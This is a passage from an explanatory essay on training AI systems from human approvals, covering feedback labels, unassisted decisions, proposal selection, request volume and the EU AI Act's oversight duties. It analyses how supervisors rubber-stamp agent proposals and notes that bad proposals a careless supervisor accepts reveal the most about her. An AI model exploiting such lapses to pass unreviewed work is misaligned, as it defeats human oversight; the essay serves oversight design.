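The Qwen Team then trained models on these conversations in several ways. The most successful method makes a response more likely if the engineer approved of it and less likely if they disapproved. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the model trained this way solved 59.8% of problems, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated all the responses equally. On an internal test the gain was larger, from 14.8% to 28.1%. These tests check the code itself, so the improvement they show doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Discarding the responses that engineers disliked produced a worse model than imitating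 everything did, apparently because bad responses still contain a lot of useful text.

The experiment doesn't establish how much the neutral label helped, because the Qwen Team doesn't report results for a model trained on data that counted moving on as approval. The successful method gives neutral responses no reward but still trains the model to imitate them as ordinary text, so a response nobody examined can become more likely.

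The rules also count "do it" as explicit approval when an engineer says it in reply to a plan. Some engineers will have read the plan and liked it. Others will have typed it for the reasons people press a key at a permission prompt, such as fatigue or workflow pressure. *The Verification Horizon* has no label to distinguish the two cases.

### Keeping some decisions unassisted

When a developer withholds some proposals to test supervisors, it can also use their unassisted decisions as training data, because the system's suggestions haven't influenced them. Discarding suspect records, as in the intensive-care simulations, may remove false labels but doesn't add independent ones.

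Suppose annotators take 10 seconds to confirm a suggested label and 60 seconds to choose one unaided. If they label 10,000 photos and the software hides its suggestion for 500 of them, this adds about seven hours of work. The developer can then estimate how often annotators would choose the system's label on their own. If the true figure is 60%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. To get the same precision from the correction formula with an attention rate of 0.15, the developer would need about 5,200 logged responses, and the result would still depend on an estimate of *a*.

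Unassisted decisions lose much of their value if the developer just adds them to the log. In the earlier nodule example, adding 100 unassisted scans left the estimate at 74%, when the true figure was 55%. The developer could instead set the final probabilities from the unassisted scans alone, which would give about 55%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Correcting the estimates for rare findings this way would therefore take many unassisted scans.

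Hiding proposals can also harm patients. If a system is right 95% of the time and the supervisor 80%, every 100 cases decided without the system will contain 15 extra errors. Asking for her judgement first and then showing the proposal avoids most of this harm. The developer trains on her first answer, and the patient benefits from both. But this takes longer in every case, and supervisors' first answers can drift towards the system's as they get used to it.

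Where the system judges better than the supervisor, the developer shouldn't treat the supervisor's unassisted answers as correct either, but can still use them to choose which cases to send to a specialist.

Asking supervisors for their own answer without showing them the current proposal removes the proposal's effect, and with it most deference. But fatigue can still affect their answers, and a supervisor with a quota may give the quickest answer that looks complete. The method also works poorly for code, because a programmer who isn't shown a proposal has to write the function herself.

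### Proposals that people are likely to refuse

A system can also learn more by choosing its proposals differently. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) considers an assistant that doesn't know how well its user can evaluate large changes. A large revision of the user's code might be better than a small patch, but she may refuse it because she can't check it.

Their model is a version of the log-odds formula in which the default moves towards refusal as proposals become harder to evaluate:

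log-odds of acceptance = *k* × (value gain − *ρ* × difficulty)

Difficulty grows with the distance between the proposal and the current draft. The assistant tries to learn *ρ*, which describes how much difficulty deters this user.

How much one response reveals about *ρ* depends on how far a small change in *ρ* would shift the chance of acceptance, *p*, compared with the randomness of the response. Raising *ρ* slightly lowers *p* in proportion to *k* × difficulty × *p*(1 − *p*). A yes-or-no response has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Statisticians measure what an observation reveals by its Fisher information, which here is the square of the shift divided by the variance:

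information = (*k* × difficulty)² × *p*(1 − *p*)

The most informative proposal is one that she is more likely to refuse than accept. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when acceptance and refusal are equally likely, and near that point it barely changes as the proposal gets slightly harder, while the other factor, the square of the difficulty, keeps growing. A slightly harder proposal is therefore more informative than an even bet. An easier one is less informative, because both factors are smaller. But the best proposal can't be extremely hard, because *p* eventually shrinks much faster than the difficulty grows, and her refusal becomes almost certain.

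In an example from the paper, *k* is 1, *ρ* is 0.5, the value gain equals the distance from the current draft, and the difficulty equals the distance squared:

| Distance | Chance of acceptance | Information about *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.3 |

The assistant learns about three times as much from a proposal the user would refuse four times out of five as from one the user is equally likely to accept or refuse. The proof requires that difficulty eventually outgrows the value gain as proposals get more ambitious. The proof covers only what the assistant learns about *ρ*, which is not the same as learning what the user wants.

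Zhu and colleagues tested a planner that accounts for what it would learn from each response. In one task, it had five proposals to guide a simulated user to her preferred design. When large changes were hard for her to evaluate, it succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for a planner that also learned about the user but planned only one step ahead. When evaluation was easy, the new planner had no advantage. In another task, the new planner succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a planner that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn. The simulated users followed the same formula that the planner assumed, so it would probably succeed less often with real people.

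Their model also has people refuse what they can't evaluate, whereas unexamined proposals usually get through an approval prompt. With acceptance and refusal swapped in the argument, the proposals that reveal most about a supervisor who approves what she hasn't examined are bad ones that she is likely to accept. In the mirror image of the table, she would accept the most informative one about 82% of the time. A developer could use such proposals only as planted errors, which the software stops before they take effect.

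Either form of the result is a reason not to reward acceptance alone, since that reward steers a system away from the responses it would learn most from. The model has no term for trust or for how hard it is to refuse, so a supervisor who accepts sweeping changes because she trusts the agent would look like one who finds them easy to evaluate.

### Asking less often and making refusal easier

Sending the supervisor fewer requests also produces better records. Suppose a programmer will read about 30 permission requests a day no matter how many she gets. If an agent sends her 200, her attention rate is 0.15. If it sends 40, the rate is 0.75, and the correction formula multiplies the variance by 1.8 instead of 44. Running commands in a sandbox, or having a second AI model review routine ones, can reduce the number of requests.

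If an agent asks a programmer to approve 40 commands instead of 200, the log must mark the other 160 as unreviewed so that they aren't counted as approvals. Asking less often mainly helps with fatigue. A programmer who approves commands because she trusts the agent will still do so, and refusing a request will take her as long as before.

The remedy for workflow pressure is to make accepting and refusing equally easy. An employer can ask for a written reason for both decisions or for neither, and can stop counting completed cases in a way that penalises corrections. But removing the small burden of refusing in the earlier example would raise the catch rate only to 47%, because the supervisor would still expect most proposals to be good.

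The form could show the system's three most likely labels in random order, without marking the top choice, and let the annotator select any of them with one key. If the system had labelled a husky as a wolf, correcting the label would then take her no more effort than confirming it. She would also find it harder to defer to the system without knowing its top choice. If she is too tired to look and presses one of the three keys at random, her errors will at least be spread across the labels instead of all supporting the system. But she has to read three labels for every photo, and if "husky" isn't among them, she still has to type it.

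For longer work, refusing can't be made as easy as accepting, because when a supervisor refuses a function, someone has to write another. The agent can reduce the difference by offering a new version without asking the supervisor to explain what was wrong. Designers can instead make accepting slower, as in the experiment that imposed a ten-second wait on people with high trust. At 200 proposals a day, the same wait on every proposal would add over half an hour to each supervisor's day.

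### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes parts of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit, policing, migration and medicine, but not most coding assistants. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

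Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Awareness may not be enough, since the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers knew that some were wrong, and their research still made them more confident in the wrong ones.

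Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention quotas or the effort of refusing. A hospital's system could have a working override button while the staff schedule leaves nobody time to use it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, the article goes further and generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That prevents one person from copying the other, though both may still defer to the system.

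Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain. A system that learns from a false finding after a radiologist signs it fits this description closely. For many systems that learn from acceptances, the developer instead collects the sign-offs, trains a new model separately and releases it as the next version. It is less clear whether the rule covers this practice.
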